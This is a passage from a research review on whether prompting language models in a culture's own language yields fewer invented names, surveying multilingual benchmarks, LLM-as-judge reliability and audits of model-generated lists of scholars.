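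The nearest evidence comes from *JuICE* (2026), a study of stories, ideas and advice that models wrote for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Its 44 annotators had each spent at least half their life in the country concerned. Two of them marked the errors in each response, and an error stayed in the dataset only if every human who checked it agreed. *JuICE* also tested an automatic method that breaks a response into claims and looks for evidence, roughly as a diligent outsider with a search engine would. It matched the annotators poorly, with an F1 score of 0.20 using Wikipedia and 0.12 using Google.

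These scores exaggerate the problem for names, because many of the errors in *JuICE* are not false statements that a search could refute. One response described black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream at modern Korean bakeries, which Korean annotators marked as unnatural. In a story set in Bangladesh, the character goes to a coffee shop where a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. Whether a singer exists is a much narrower question that a search can often answer. Still, the scores are a reason not to assume that an outsider with access to Google can judge answers as well as a local.

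Using native speakers does not guarantee a usable measurement either. In *Investigating Hallucination in Conversations for Low Resource Languages*, Das, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested six models on everyday conversations in Hindi, Farsi and Mandarin, and concluded that the models hallucinated very little in Mandarin and considerably more in the other two. Native speakers reviewed the outputs, but the paper reports neither a count of their verdicts nor a measure of agreement. Its numbers are automatic scores, which do not always support the conclusion. On one of the two sets of conversations, GPT-3.5 was worst at matching the meaning of a reference reply in Mandarin, where it scored 27, compared with 30 in Farsi and 55 in Hindi.

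Das and colleagues also use "hallucination" for replies that are merely irrelevant. When one speaker asked in Hindi how old the other's children were, GPT-3.5 answered that it would be happy to help with the question. That reply contains no false fact or invented person. The study therefore offers little support for the idea that models invent fewer names in Chinese.

*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of native judgements. Volunteers wrote riddles about their own cultures, and native speakers labelled 68,067 distinct model answers in 48 languages. In 19 communities, a second native speaker relabelled some of the answers. The two labellers agreed well on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.80), although κ ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda.

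The annotators agreed much less on what kind of error an answer contained, with κ at 0.31, or 0.41 when near misses received partial credit. They often disagreed about whether an answer was "hallucinated" or "right category, wrong entity", a distinction that resembles the one between an invented name and a real person who is the wrong answer. Part of the disagreement comes from the riddle guidelines, which define "hallucinated" to include irrelevant answers. An annotator therefore gave that label to the Reichstag fire, a real event of 1933, when a model offered it as the answer to a riddle about 9 November. Sorting the rejected Chinese names by type would therefore need more precise questions, such as whether any public figure has this name and what that person does.

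### Language models as judges

A language model can check thousands of names for little money and can read both scripts. Nguyen and colleagues compared the judgments of two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with those of their native speakers. When judging whether an answer was correct, each model agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another (κ between 0.79 and 0.81).

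The average hides errors that would matter for a list of singers. The judges rejected 25 to 29 per cent of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the reference answer, but only about 5 per cent of those the speakers had simply marked correct. Both judges also accepted 9.0 per cent of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that humans had rejected, and 6.9 per cent of those from GPT-5.5. Agreement with humans varied from 0.65 in Swahili to 0.98 in Belarusian and Catalan. Adding a second judge helps only partly, since the two shared about two-thirds of their errors. Their disagreements were still useful, because the human annotators also disagreed on 27 per cent of the answers that split the judges, over eight times as often as where the judges agreed.

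A less encouraging result comes from *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), which tested whether five models gave consistent verdicts across 25 languages. Agreement averaged only about 0.3 on Fleiss' κ, a version of the statistic for more than two sets of ratings, and was particularly poor in languages with little training data. Increasing model size did not directly improve consistency. The study did not measure agreement with people, but inconsistency across languages could distort a comparison between English and Chinese prompts.

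An LLM judge may also rank models fairly well while misjudging many individual answers. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a 2024 evaluation in which GPT-4-32K scored answers directly. Its agreement with humans was only 0.31 on the same κ, and was particularly low in Bengali and Odia. When GPT-4-32K and the humans instead compared answers in pairs, their rankings of the models were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

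The results for truthfulness are closer to those for the riddles. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), the best judge model agreed with human evaluators in every language tested about as well as the evaluators agreed with one another. But judge models often failed to flag any uninformative responses, which would be a problem in an experiment that allows models to abstain.

Software can also check names against a reference list or database, without a judge. This is fast and consistent, but it rejects the name of any real person whom the list omits or spells differently. In *CulturalRiddles*, requiring an exact match with the reference answer missed about 47 per cent of correct answers.

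### A better protocol

Evaluators of Chinese names should be able to read Chinese and should see each name in characters with pinyin beside it, whatever the language of the prompt. An English prompt can ask the model for both, because adding the characters afterwards would mean guessing which of several names the pinyin stood for. A single factual question would replace the two wordings: is there a public record of a person with this name in this profession? Evaluators could answer yes, no or unable to tell, and save a link to the page that persuaded them. For a rejected name, they would record whether it belonged to a known person in another profession.

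The evaluators should not know which prompt produced a name. In *Halluverse-M^3*, the annotators worked without seeing the hallucination labels or any other information about the data. Whoever settles disagreements should not know the prompt either, since a researcher who expects Chinese prompts to do better may search longer for names from those prompts. The team should report the level of agreement among evaluators before disputes were settled.

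To estimate r and q, researchers can add names to the task that they already know are real or invented. The real names should include those of obscure people, because a test with famous singers such as Jay Chou and Faye Wong would overstate the evaluators' accuracy. The invented names should resemble those that models produce, and a Chinese-speaking expert would first have to search thoroughly to check that they don't belong to real people.

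Fiedler warns against estimating a judge's error rates once and applying them to everything under comparison. For the Chinese names, this means estimating the error rates separately for names from English prompts and names from Chinese prompts. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) similarly corrects the number of hallucinations that a detection model finds in each language, using the model's precision and recall in that language.

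Testing 100 known real names in each condition would be enough to detect the most worrying case, a 16-point imbalance in how often evaluators reject real names. If they reject about 10 per cent of real names, the margin of error on the difference between the two rejection rates would be roughly 8 points. Known real names are also more useful here than known invented ones. In Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty of a corrected rate, the part due to r, the rate at which evaluators reject real names, is weighted by p², where p is the true validity rate. The part due to q, the rate at which they accept invented names, is weighted by (1 − p)². If p is 85 per cent, r is 0.1 and q is 0.2, the best mix would be about four real names for every invented one.

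Correcting for the workers' errors makes the result less precise, even if the error rates are known exactly. In the example where workers accept a fifth of invented names, the corrected gap of 18 points has a 95 per cent interval of about 5 to 31, compared with 4 to 25 for the uncorrected gap. Restoring the original margin of error would take about 164 names per condition instead of 105. If American workers and Chinese readers both judged those names, the study would also provide the missing comparison between outside and native evaluators.

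## Benchmarks that ask the same question in two languages

Several research teams have asked language models the same factual questions in more than one language. These tests measure how well a model recalls or recognises facts, not how often it invents people. They are still relevant to the Chinese names, because a model that recalls more real singers when prompted in Chinese has fewer gaps to fill with invented ones.

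The largest of these tests, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), collects over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Most come from school and university exams, professional qualifications and licensing tests such as those for drivers. Native speakers checked the questions for copying errors, and GPT-5.5 translated each question and its four options into English. About two dozen models then answered both versions. A model's in-language advantage is its accuracy in the original language minus its accuracy on the English translation, so a negative figure means it did better in English.

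### Four types of knowledge

Exam questions differ in how much their answers depend on a place. Romanou and colleagues distinguish four types.

| Type | How the answer depends on a place | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | It is the same everywhere | Mathematics, physical laws, anatomy |
| Region-conditional | It changes with local rules or conventions | Voting ages, speed limits |
| Region-anchored | It is a fixed fact about a region, well documented worldwide | Capitals, major wars, internationally known figures |
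| Region-embedded | It is a fixed fact about a region, found mainly in local sources | Folk instruments, cooking techniques, local historical figures |

Faye Wong's profession would be a region-anchored fact, since English reference works cover her career. The profession of a Sichuan opera singer with an entry only in a Chinese encyclopedia would be region-embedded. A model trained mostly on English text could have learnt about Faye Wong from English pages, but its training data probably mentioned the opera singer only in Chinese.

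GPT-5.5 also assigned the types. In a sample of 100 questions, it agreed with two human annotators about 80 per cent of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 76 per cent of the time. Nobody measured how much English text exists about each fact, so a region-embedded fact is one that GPT-5.5 classified as poorly documented in English. Because GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, its labels may partly reflect which facts were unfamiliar to it.

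### Accuracy in the original language and in English

The strongest models did clearly better on region-embedded questions in the original language, but Llama 3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did better in English. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with every language weighted equally.

| Model | Region-embedded, original | Region-embedded, English | Region-agnostic, original | Region-agnostic, English |
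|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.2 | 63.3 | 81.1 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0 | 60.8 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 57.0 | 51.0 | 70.9 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 29.5 | 35.4 | 37.5 | 53.8 |

GPT-5.5 has an in-language advantage of 9.1 points on region-embedded questions. Some of that advantage may have nothing to do with local facts, because the model also did 2.7 points better in the original language on region-agnostic questions. Mathematics and physics are the same in every country, so these questions can serve as a control. Subtracting their in-language advantage from the one for region-embedded questions gives a difference in differences:

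(72.5 − 63.4) − (78.7 − 76.0) = 9.1 − 2.7 = 6.4 points

The original language therefore helped GPT-5.5 by 6.4 points more on local facts than on universal ones. The difference was 6.3 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 5.2 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.2 for Gemma 4-31B.

For Llama 3.1-8B, the figure is even larger, although the model did better in English on both types of question:

(29.5 − 35.4) − (37.5 − 53.8) = −5.9 − (−16.3) = 10.4 points

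Llama scored 16.3 points lower in the original language than in English on questions about universal facts, but only 5.9 points lower on region-embedded questions, which test local facts. Its English score on the region-embedded questions was already close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so it had little room to fall. The smaller drop therefore does not show that the local language helped Llama recall local facts and so offset some of its trouble with the language.

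To correct roughly for guessing, suppose a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75.

| Model and type of question | Known in English | Known in the original language | Original as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, region-agnostic | 68.0% | 71.6% | 105% |
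| GPT-5.5, region-embedded | 51.2% | 63.3% | 124% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, region-agnostic | 38.4% | 16.7% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, region-embedded | 13.9% | 6.0% | 43% |

By this estimate, Llama knew 43 per cent as many answers in the original language as in English, for local and universal facts alike. Its 10.4 points are what we would expect if difficulty with the language had reduced both types of knowledge in the same proportion, so they are not evidence that the local language helps Llama with local facts. GPT-5.5's advantage on local facts remains after the correction.

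A separate analysis by Romanou and colleagues also suggests that Llama's main problem is the language. Of the questions Llama answered correctly in English, it got 57.5 per cent of those about particular regions and 54.2 per cent of the region-agnostic ones wrong in the original language.

For the strongest models, the extra benefit of the original language almost disappears on region-anchored questions. GPT-5.5's in-language advantage on these questions was 3.6 points, only 0.9 more than on the region-agnostic control. The difference from the control was −0.9 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.7. If singers follow the same pattern, a Chinese prompt should help a strong model much more with an obscure opera singer than with Faye Wong. On region-conditional questions, such as those about local laws, the extra benefit was 1.9 points for GPT-5.5, 2.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and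 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7.

These averages reflect differences across many languages. Romanou and colleagues tested each of four leading models separately in each language, using all the questions whose answers concern a particular region. Of 355 model-language pairs, 210 showed a statistically significant difference, and in 208 of those the model did better in the original language. Models with publicly available weights, which are mostly weaker, did better in English in 674 of 855 significant results.

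Asking in English still helped the strong models with some questions. GPT-5.5 answered 4.4 per cent of the regional questions correctly only in English, compared with 11.6 per cent only in the original language. Someone who asked in both languages could find more real names than someone who asked in only one, if they could tell which answers were right.

### Facts that models miss in both languages

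Changing the language cannot help with a fact that a model has never learnt. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the 23 models they analysed, taken together, did no better than chance on it in either language. This was true of 13.6 per cent of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions. An individual model may still know some of the answers, since four of the 23 models could answer a question correctly and the group would still score below the 25 per cent expected by chance.

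The share varied greatly by country. It was 34 per cent for Ghana and 30 per cent for Nigeria, each with thousands of questions. On about half of Nigeria's knowledge-dark questions, the models did significantly worse than chance, which ignorance alone would not cause. The models may have learned the same false information or picked the same plausible wrong option, although a mistake in the answer key would have the same effect.

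### Countries that share a language

The in-language advantage also differs among countries that share a language. Across 22 models, asking in Spanish rather than English raised average accuracy on regional questions by 2.3 points for Costa Rica and 1.4 for Cuba, but lowered it by 1.6 points for Uruguay and 4.4 for Panama. The average gain for Spanish-speaking countries was only 0.2 points. The figure for Panama comes from just 40 questions but still differs significantly from that average.

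Results for Chinese were similarly split. Asking in Chinese raised average accuracy by 3.6 points on questions from mainland China and lowered it by 1.2 points on questions from Hong Kong. This may be because English is an official language in Hong Kong, so more local facts appear in English documents. A result for "Chinese names" could therefore depend on how many of the sampled singers are from Hong Kong rather than the mainland.

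### Translation and the direction of error

GPT-5.5 produced all the English versions in INCLUDE-2.0, and people did not fully check them. A poor translation can make a question harder or even impossible to answer, which lowers the English score and makes the original language look better. The region-agnostic control removes this problem only if translation damages regional and region-agnostic questions equally, but local facts are probably harder to translate. A folk instrument, unlike a physical law, may have no standard English name, and 王伟 becomes "Wang Wei", a spelling shared by several Chinese names.

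Translation can make questions about language itself unanswerable. If an exam asks which of four words is misspelled, the English version may contain no misspelling. Language and linguistics is the largest of the benchmark's 29 subjects, with 28,000 questions. The exam papers may also have appeared online in the original language, so a model could have seen some questions during training and remembered the answers. Romanou and colleagues say that translation quality could produce the pattern they observed. The 6.4 points for GPT-5.5 may thus overstate how much the original language helps a model recall local facts.

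When researchers write questions in English and translate them into other languages, as in the next benchmark, translation errors have the opposite effect and make models look better in English.

### Tests in which English did better

Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Know About My Nation?* that models often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in its main language. Their benchmark, XNationQA, covers 1,760 wars, national leaders, monuments and national parks in nine countries. They took the entries mainly from lists in the English Wikipedia, wrote four versions of each question in English and translated them into six other languages, for a total of 49,280 multiple-choice questions. A typical question asks for a leader's year of birth or the region where a national park lies.

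GPT-4, the strongest of the eight models in the main comparison, located 97 per cent of the national parks correctly in English and 60 per cent in Chinese. For leaders' years of birth, it scored 62 per cent in English and 48 per cent in Chinese. These figures average over all nine countries, so they mainly show how much worse GPT-4 did in Chinese overall. But Tanwar and colleagues also compared languages for each country and found that the local language often did not give the best results, even for questions about that country. The models were often more accurate on questions about China, India and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain, although they did worse in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese than in German and Spanish.

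The team also measured how many facts a model could recall in every language. Of the monuments that GPT-4 located correctly in at least one of the seven languages, it located 63 per cent in all of them. For Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained mainly on a few European languages, the share was 2 per cent, or 83 per cent when the team counted only languages well represented in the model's training data. Mixtral's knowledge therefore transferred easily between those languages but hardly at all to the others.

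The design helps to explain why English did better. The questions cover wars, heads of state and UNESCO World Heritage sites with entries in English Wikipedia. These are mostly region-anchored facts, for which INCLUDE-2.0 found little extra benefit from the original language, even in the strongest models. The translations also put the other languages at a disadvantage. Language experts rated the grammar and fluency of a sample highly, but a fluent question can still contain an unfamiliar version of a park's name. The models in the main comparison are also old by the standards of late 2026.

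*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health. Native speakers wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The models had to write their own answers, so they could not guess from a list of options. On average, they did best in English, with 20.1 per cent of answers correct, compared with 11.2 per cent in Yorùbá. Loss in translation cannot explain this result, because it should have hurt the English version. Old models cannot explain it either, because the eight included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

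The same questions about the United States and the United Kingdom provide a control.

| Country in the question | Correct in English | Correct in Yorùbá | Yorùbá as a share of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1% | 11.2% | 56% |
| United Kingdom | 49.2% | 27.5% | 56% |
| United States | 50.2% | 26.6% | 53% |

Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered the models' scores by about 9 percentage points on Nigerian questions and 24 on American ones. But for each of the three countries, the models kept just over half of their English score. As with Llama 3.1-8B, the drop in points was smaller for Nigeria because the English score was lower to begin with, and there is no sign that Yorùbá gave the models better access to facts about Nigeria.

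Letting the models answer in English made almost no difference either. When they were asked questions in a Nigerian language but told to answer in English, their average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and 1.9 points, depending on the language. Writing the answer in Yorùbá was therefore not the difficulty. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models lack most of the facts in every language, since none got more than 31 per cent of the Nigerian questions right in any of the five languages.

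The results for individual models are less uniform. GPT-5.6 scored 28 per cent in English, 31 in Igbo, 29 in Hausa and 22 in Yorùbá. With only 100 questions per language, its small leads in Igbo and Hausa could easily be due to chance. But they suggest that a strong model may perform little or no worse in some languages that have far less text online than English.

### Everyday questions

The best support for matching the prompt's language to the culture comes from questions about daily life. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, asked eight models questions such as the age at which children start preschool in China. Their Dual Evaluation Framework varies the country and the language separately, so each model also answers questions about China in English and about the United States in Chinese. The models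 wrote short answers instead of choosing from a list.

On questions about China, the models scored an average of 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English. On questions about Indonesia, they scored 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. On questions about Iran, they scored about one point lower in Persian than in English, which the researchers attribute to models such as Bloomz-7B that had little or no Persian in their training data.

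Questions about American life can serve as the control. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 on questions about Chinese life when asked in Chinese and 70 when asked in English. On questions about American life, it scored 82 in Chinese and 83 in English. The difference in differences is (76 − 70) − (82 − 83) = 7 points, so a general advantage in Chinese does not explain the gap. Part of the gap could still come from the marking. If the accepted answer to a question about snacks is "candied hawthorn", a model that answers "tanghulu" in English would be right but might get no credit.

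A later contest on everyday knowledge, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), gave similar results for China. The team K-NLPers scored 78 in Chinese and 66 in English, and another team, GUIR, scored 71 and 62. A third team, king001, scored 100 in both languages. The results for Ethiopia were mixed. K-NLPers scored 12 points higher in Amharic than in English, while GUIR scored 12 points lower.

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found an even larger advantage for matched languages when they tested 14 models in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*. They paired each of 13 languages with one country and translated about 800 questions into those languages. The questions ask which country a city, artist, politician or festival belongs to. Llama-3-70B answered wrongly 2.4 per cent of the time when the question was in the language of the right country, and 9.9 per cent of the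 time when it was in another. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the error rates were 10 and 46 per cent. All 14 models showed a statistically significant difference in the same direction.

This design has a serious weakness, because a model can use the language of the question to guess the answer. If a model has learned nothing about the artist Rashed Al Shashai but tends to name an Arab country when asked in Arabic, it has a good chance of correctly answering "Saudi Arabia". A model that always named the country paired with the prompting language would make no errors on matched questions and get every other question wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues do not separate this kind of guessing from recall. They also compare the matched language with the average of the other twelve, not with English alone. A model could therefore answer questions about Nepal more accurately in Nepali than in Thai or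 Swahili, but less accurately than in English.

The check on Chinese names does not have the first weakness. A Chinese prompt may well make a model more likely to give Chinese names, but an evaluator should accept a name only if it belongs to a real person in the right profession.

### Why the results differ

Model strength explains part of the pattern. On the same region-embedded questions in INCLUDE-2.0, GPT-5.5 did better in the original language and Llama 3.1-8B did better in English. A weak model may have learnt a local fact from text in the local language but fail to understand a question in that language. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since Gemma 4-31B had an in-language advantage of 6.0 points on region-embedded questions, compared with 1.4 for the earlier and only slightly smaller Gemma 3-27B. Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger models with public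 weights had a smaller gap between English and the original language on region-agnostic questions.

A model's skill in a language depends heavily on how much text in that language it was trained on. Asking the everyday questions in Chinese or Indonesian gave models an advantage, but asking them in Persian did not. In NaijaFacts, accuracy fell most in Yorùbá. It fell by less than 3 points in Nigerian Pidgin, although Pidgin has the fewest Wikipedia articles of the four Nigerian languages. Pidgin draws much of its vocabulary from English, so a model can understand much of it through English.

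The language in which people have written about a fact matters too, and it isn't always the main language of the country. Nigeria's statistical agencies publish their reports in English, so there is little reason to expect a model to recall a fertility rate better in Yorùbá. By contrast, people mostly use Chinese to discuss everyday habits in China. This may be why Afolabi and colleagues found no benefit from local languages while Ying and colleagues did, even though the models in the earlier study were weaker.

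Models are trained on a great deal of Chinese text, and people discuss Chinese singers mainly in Chinese. The benchmarks therefore give some reason to expect a gain from prompting in Chinese like the one in the names experiment, at least in models that handle Chinese well. They give much less reason to expect a gain from asking about Nigerian singers in Yorùbá.

### Wrong answers, invented names and abstentions

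Multiple-choice questions supply the options, so a model that answers wrongly has usually chosen a real person or place rather than invented a name. They also test recognition, which is easier than recall. A model might pick a Sichuan opera singer out of four names and still be unable to produce that name when asked for a list.

Higher accuracy does not guarantee fewer invented names. On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers, because it hardly ever abstained. Changing the prompting language could similarly raise both accuracy and the number of wrong answers, and tests that count only correct answers cannot rule this out.

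*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* measured false content directly in long answers from 11 models in 30 languages. It estimated that 7 to 12 per cent of the tokens in an average answer were hallucinated, depending on the model. The hallucination rate was not related to how much text a language has online. It was lowest in Sindhi, which has about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, and highest in Hebrew. Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, so those answers contained more false material in total but not a higher proportion of it.

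This result does not rule out an effect of the prompting language. The questions for each language came from articles in that language's Wikipedia, so the subjects changed along with the language. The Sindhi questions may have been easier. The study also counts tokens, and an invented name is only a few tokens in a long answer that may otherwise be correct.

Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, reached a different conclusion. They tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic, and found consistently higher hallucination rates in languages with less text, particularly Icelandic. The worst case was Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with at least one hallucination in up to 60 per cent of its answers. The share of answers containing a hallucination can change differently from the share of hallucinated tokens, because one false name makes a whole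 answer count as hallucinated, however long it is. Neither study separates invented names from other hallucinations.

Recent tests with open answers also give little evidence on whether models abstain more in some languages than in others. NaijaFacts marks refusals, empty responses and false figures all as incorrect, so its low scores in Yorùbá could hide a change in how often models refuse. *HealMed* (2026) counts refusals separately, on open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o never refused in English but refused 1.5 per cent of the time in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu. Gemini 3 Flash never refused in any language. If models refuse as rarely when asked to name singers, most of their failures of recall will produce wrong answers or shorter lists.

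*FactNet* (2026) sorts answers into correct, hallucinated and refused, which is closer to what a study of names needs. GPT-4o's refusal rate was 2.1 to 3.5 per cent across three language groups. But the questions used English names and labels, so these figures do not show the effect of changing the prompting language. *SWORD* (2026) lets models answer "Unsure" in several languages, but it asks them to judge a given statement. A model can reject a false statement about a singer and still invent a singer when asked for a name.

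## Audits of the names models give in lists and stories

Most benchmark questions have one known answer, but a user who asks for ten singers leaves the choice of names to the model. Requests for scholars are closer to the Chinese experiment, because software can check every name a model gives against publication records, which list millions of real scholars. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six models with public weights, always in English, to list scientists who had published in American Physical Society journals. They repeated each request three times a day for a month and counted a name as real if it appeared among the 468,090 authors in the society's records.

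Most of the names were real when the request was about a large field or established scientists. The table gives the percentage of real names for the four models that answered most of the requests.

| Physicists requested | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed matter physics | 90 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| Physics education research | 70 | 32 | 90 | 72 |
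| Active in the 1950s | 100 | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| Active in the 2000s | No valid list | 70 | 90 | 93 |
| Senior | 100 | 100 | 92 | 87 |
| Early-career | 78 | 20 | 10 | 77 |

Accuracy was lower for physics education research, which has about 1,000 authors in the records, than for condensed matter physics, which has about 86,000. It fell furthest for early-career physicists, about whom there is less text. These figures are less firm than a month of repeated requests suggests. Mixtral gave the same early-career list every time, so its 20 per cent accuracy represents two real names out of ten. Llama 3 70B named only one real physicist, whose first and last papers were 39 years apart.

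Llama 3 8B did much better on early-career physicists than the larger Llama 3 70B, which Barolo and colleagues call surprising. Accidental matches may explain the result. About 68 per cent of the 8B model's names matched authors who had published for ten years or less, but only 10 per cent matched anyone who had started within the past ten years. Most of the matches were therefore people with short careers that began more than ten years ago. On average, they ranked near the 21st percentile for number of publications. A small model is unlikely to have memorised such obscure people. It more probably combined common first names and surnames, some of which happened to match a real author. Many of the names that passed the check may therefore be invented.

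The check could also reject real people. The society's records end in 2020, but the Llama models' training data ran into 2023, so the check would class a physicist who first published there in 2021 as not real.

A reference given with a name did not prove that the name was correct either. For the two fields, Barolo and colleagues also asked for the DOI (the permanent identifier of a published article) of a paper by each expert. About 95 per cent of Llama 3 8B's DOIs existed, but the model almost never combined a real author and a real DOI with the right field. Gemma 2 9B gave every expert in physics education the same DOI, which belonged to no publication.

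The models also answered requests that made no sense. Barolo and colleagues asked for physicists who were "statistical twins" of the politician Kamala Harris, the television character Sheldon Cooper and people they had made up. Only Gemma 2 9B declined the request about Harris, and names missing from the records were more common in answers to these requests. When the reference was a real physicist with a Spanish name, the Llama models tended to return Hispanic names. A personal name can therefore act as a cultural cue, whether or not the models could name suitable people.

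### Prompting language and location

*Whose Name Comes Up?* is the main title of two later audits. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026) tested what users can do to get better lists. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the prompting language from that of the user's location. They asked 43 models, in English, German or Spanish, to name one, five or ten professors in biology, computer science, mathematics, physics, psychology or sociology. Each prompt gave the model the role of a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a recruiter looking for staff, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa.

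The audit collected 928,800 responses, of which 86 per cent were usable. Software looked up the names in two databases, one covering 6.7 million scholars. In a sample of 38 recommendations, its results matched human annotators' judgements of whether the scholar existed about 95 per cent of the time.

The prompting language made almost no difference to the share of real names, which was 74 per cent in English, 73 in German and 72 in Spanish. Location mattered far more, with the share ranging from 57 per cent for South Africa to 84 for Japan. The model mattered most, with OLMo 2 13B at 22 per cent and Mistral Large at 92. In the audit's statistical analysis, the model accounted for about 23 per cent of the variation in the share, location for 5 per cent and language for practically none.

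This does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, who got more valid Chinese names from Chinese prompts. Their claim concerns a match between language and culture, while these figures average each language over all five locations. Suppose Spanish raised the share of real names by 12 points for a user in Ecuador and lowered it by 3 points for users in each of the other four countries. The average effect would be (12 − 4 × 3)/5 = 0, even though matching the language to the country had helped in Ecuador. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues estimate one effect for each language and one for each location, without testing particular combinations. Their data include German prompts about Germany and Spanish prompts about Ecuador, which would allow that comparison.

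Even a proper comparison might find a smaller effect of language than the Chinese experiment did. Professors in most of these fields publish in English, and their names look nearly the same in English, German and Spanish. Facts about them resemble the region-anchored facts for which using the original language helped strong models only a little. Chinese singers differ because people write about them mainly in Chinese, which uses a different script.

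The share of real names rose with the length of the list, from 67 per cent for one name to 74 for five and 78 for ten. This is unexpected if models invent names to fill a quota, since a longer list should then contain a higher share of invented ones. Repetition may explain some of the rise, because longer lists contained many more duplicates and a real name given twice might count twice. Ten is also a small number in fields with hundreds of thousands of scholars. Barolo and colleagues found more unmatched names when they asked for the top 100 physicists, and Llama 3.1 8B repeated names so often that only 41 per cent of its entries were distinct. Asking for more names probably leads to more invention only when a model nears the limit of what it can recall, and for local singers that limit may be well below ten.

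Models declined 7 per cent of requests in English, 6 per cent in German and 3 per cent in Spanish. If they mostly declined requests they would have answered badly, the extra refusals in English may explain the small lead English has in real names.

Some responses are hard to classify as either a refusal or an answer. *Remembering Unequally*, a study of how well models reconstruct lists of a scholar's co-authors, gives examples of what it calls ungrounded responses. In one, the model supplied five full names as what a "hypothetical search" might return, then told the user to verify them. An audit could count this response as an abstention or as five names, and a user in a hurry may copy the names without the warning.

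### South Africa and Japan

These prompts gave the user's location only as a cultural cue and did not ask for scholars who worked in that country. The cue still changed the lists considerably.

| User's location | Real names | Real scholars based in that country | Ethnic diversity (0 to 1) | Scholars in the top third for publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | 77% | 45% | 0.28 | 19% |
| Germany | 71% | 74% | 0.26 | 33% |
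| Japan | 84% | 92% | 0.02 | 50% |
| Canada | 74% | 58% | 0.32 | 34% |
| South Africa | 57% | 73% | 0.28 | 20% |

The figures for scholars based in the country are probably too high, because lists with only one name averaged an implausible 1.00 on this measure. The ethnic labels are also rough. Software guessed them from names, and two people who did the same task by hand agreed on only 64 of 100 names.

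The lists for Japan had the highest share of real names. They were also by far the most ethnically uniform, and half of the scholars on them were in the top third for publications, a larger share than for any other location. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that databases often merge people who share a romanised Asian name into one record, which could make them look like one unusually prominent person in the training data.

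The way the audit looked up names could have the same effect, even if the training data played no part. As with Chinese names in pinyin, an invented Japanese name in Latin letters can easily match a real person by chance, especially in a database of millions. When several scholars shared a name in the second database, the software chose the most cited, so an invented name could be counted as a real and eminent scholar. The scores for academic field offer some support for this explanation, because accidental matches would often be in the wrong field. Of the scholars found for Japan, 60 per cent worked in the requested field, compared with 64 per cent for Germany and 69 per cent for South Africa.

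Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues give no cause for the low South African figure. A shortage of South African scholars in the training data seems unlikely to explain it, because Ecuador must have fewer and still reached 77 per cent. Fewer than half of the real scholars the models named for Ecuador worked there, so the models may have filled those lists with well-known people from elsewhere. For South Africa they mostly gave local names, and may have run out. The South African lists also had the most duplicates, which fits this explanation.

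Accidental matches could produce the same contrast. An invented Spanish name can match a scholar in Spain or Mexico, and the audit would then record a real person in the wrong country. An invented Zulu or Afrikaans name is far less likely to match anyone. If so, models may invent names about as often for Ecuador as for South Africa, but fewer of the invented South African names would match someone in the database. Searching by hand for a few hundred names from each country, with their stated universities, would help to decide between the two explanations.

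### Foods, books and songs in free writing

In a story, a model can avoid naming anything specific. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines what seven models mention in short texts about daily life. A typical task is to write about 50 words on a person from China having dinner. Other prompts concern drinks, clothes, books, music and transport, and the full set covers 13 languages and 19 countries and regions. Some prompts state the country, some give only a typical name such as Juan, and some contain no cultural cue. Each model answered every prompt 500 times.

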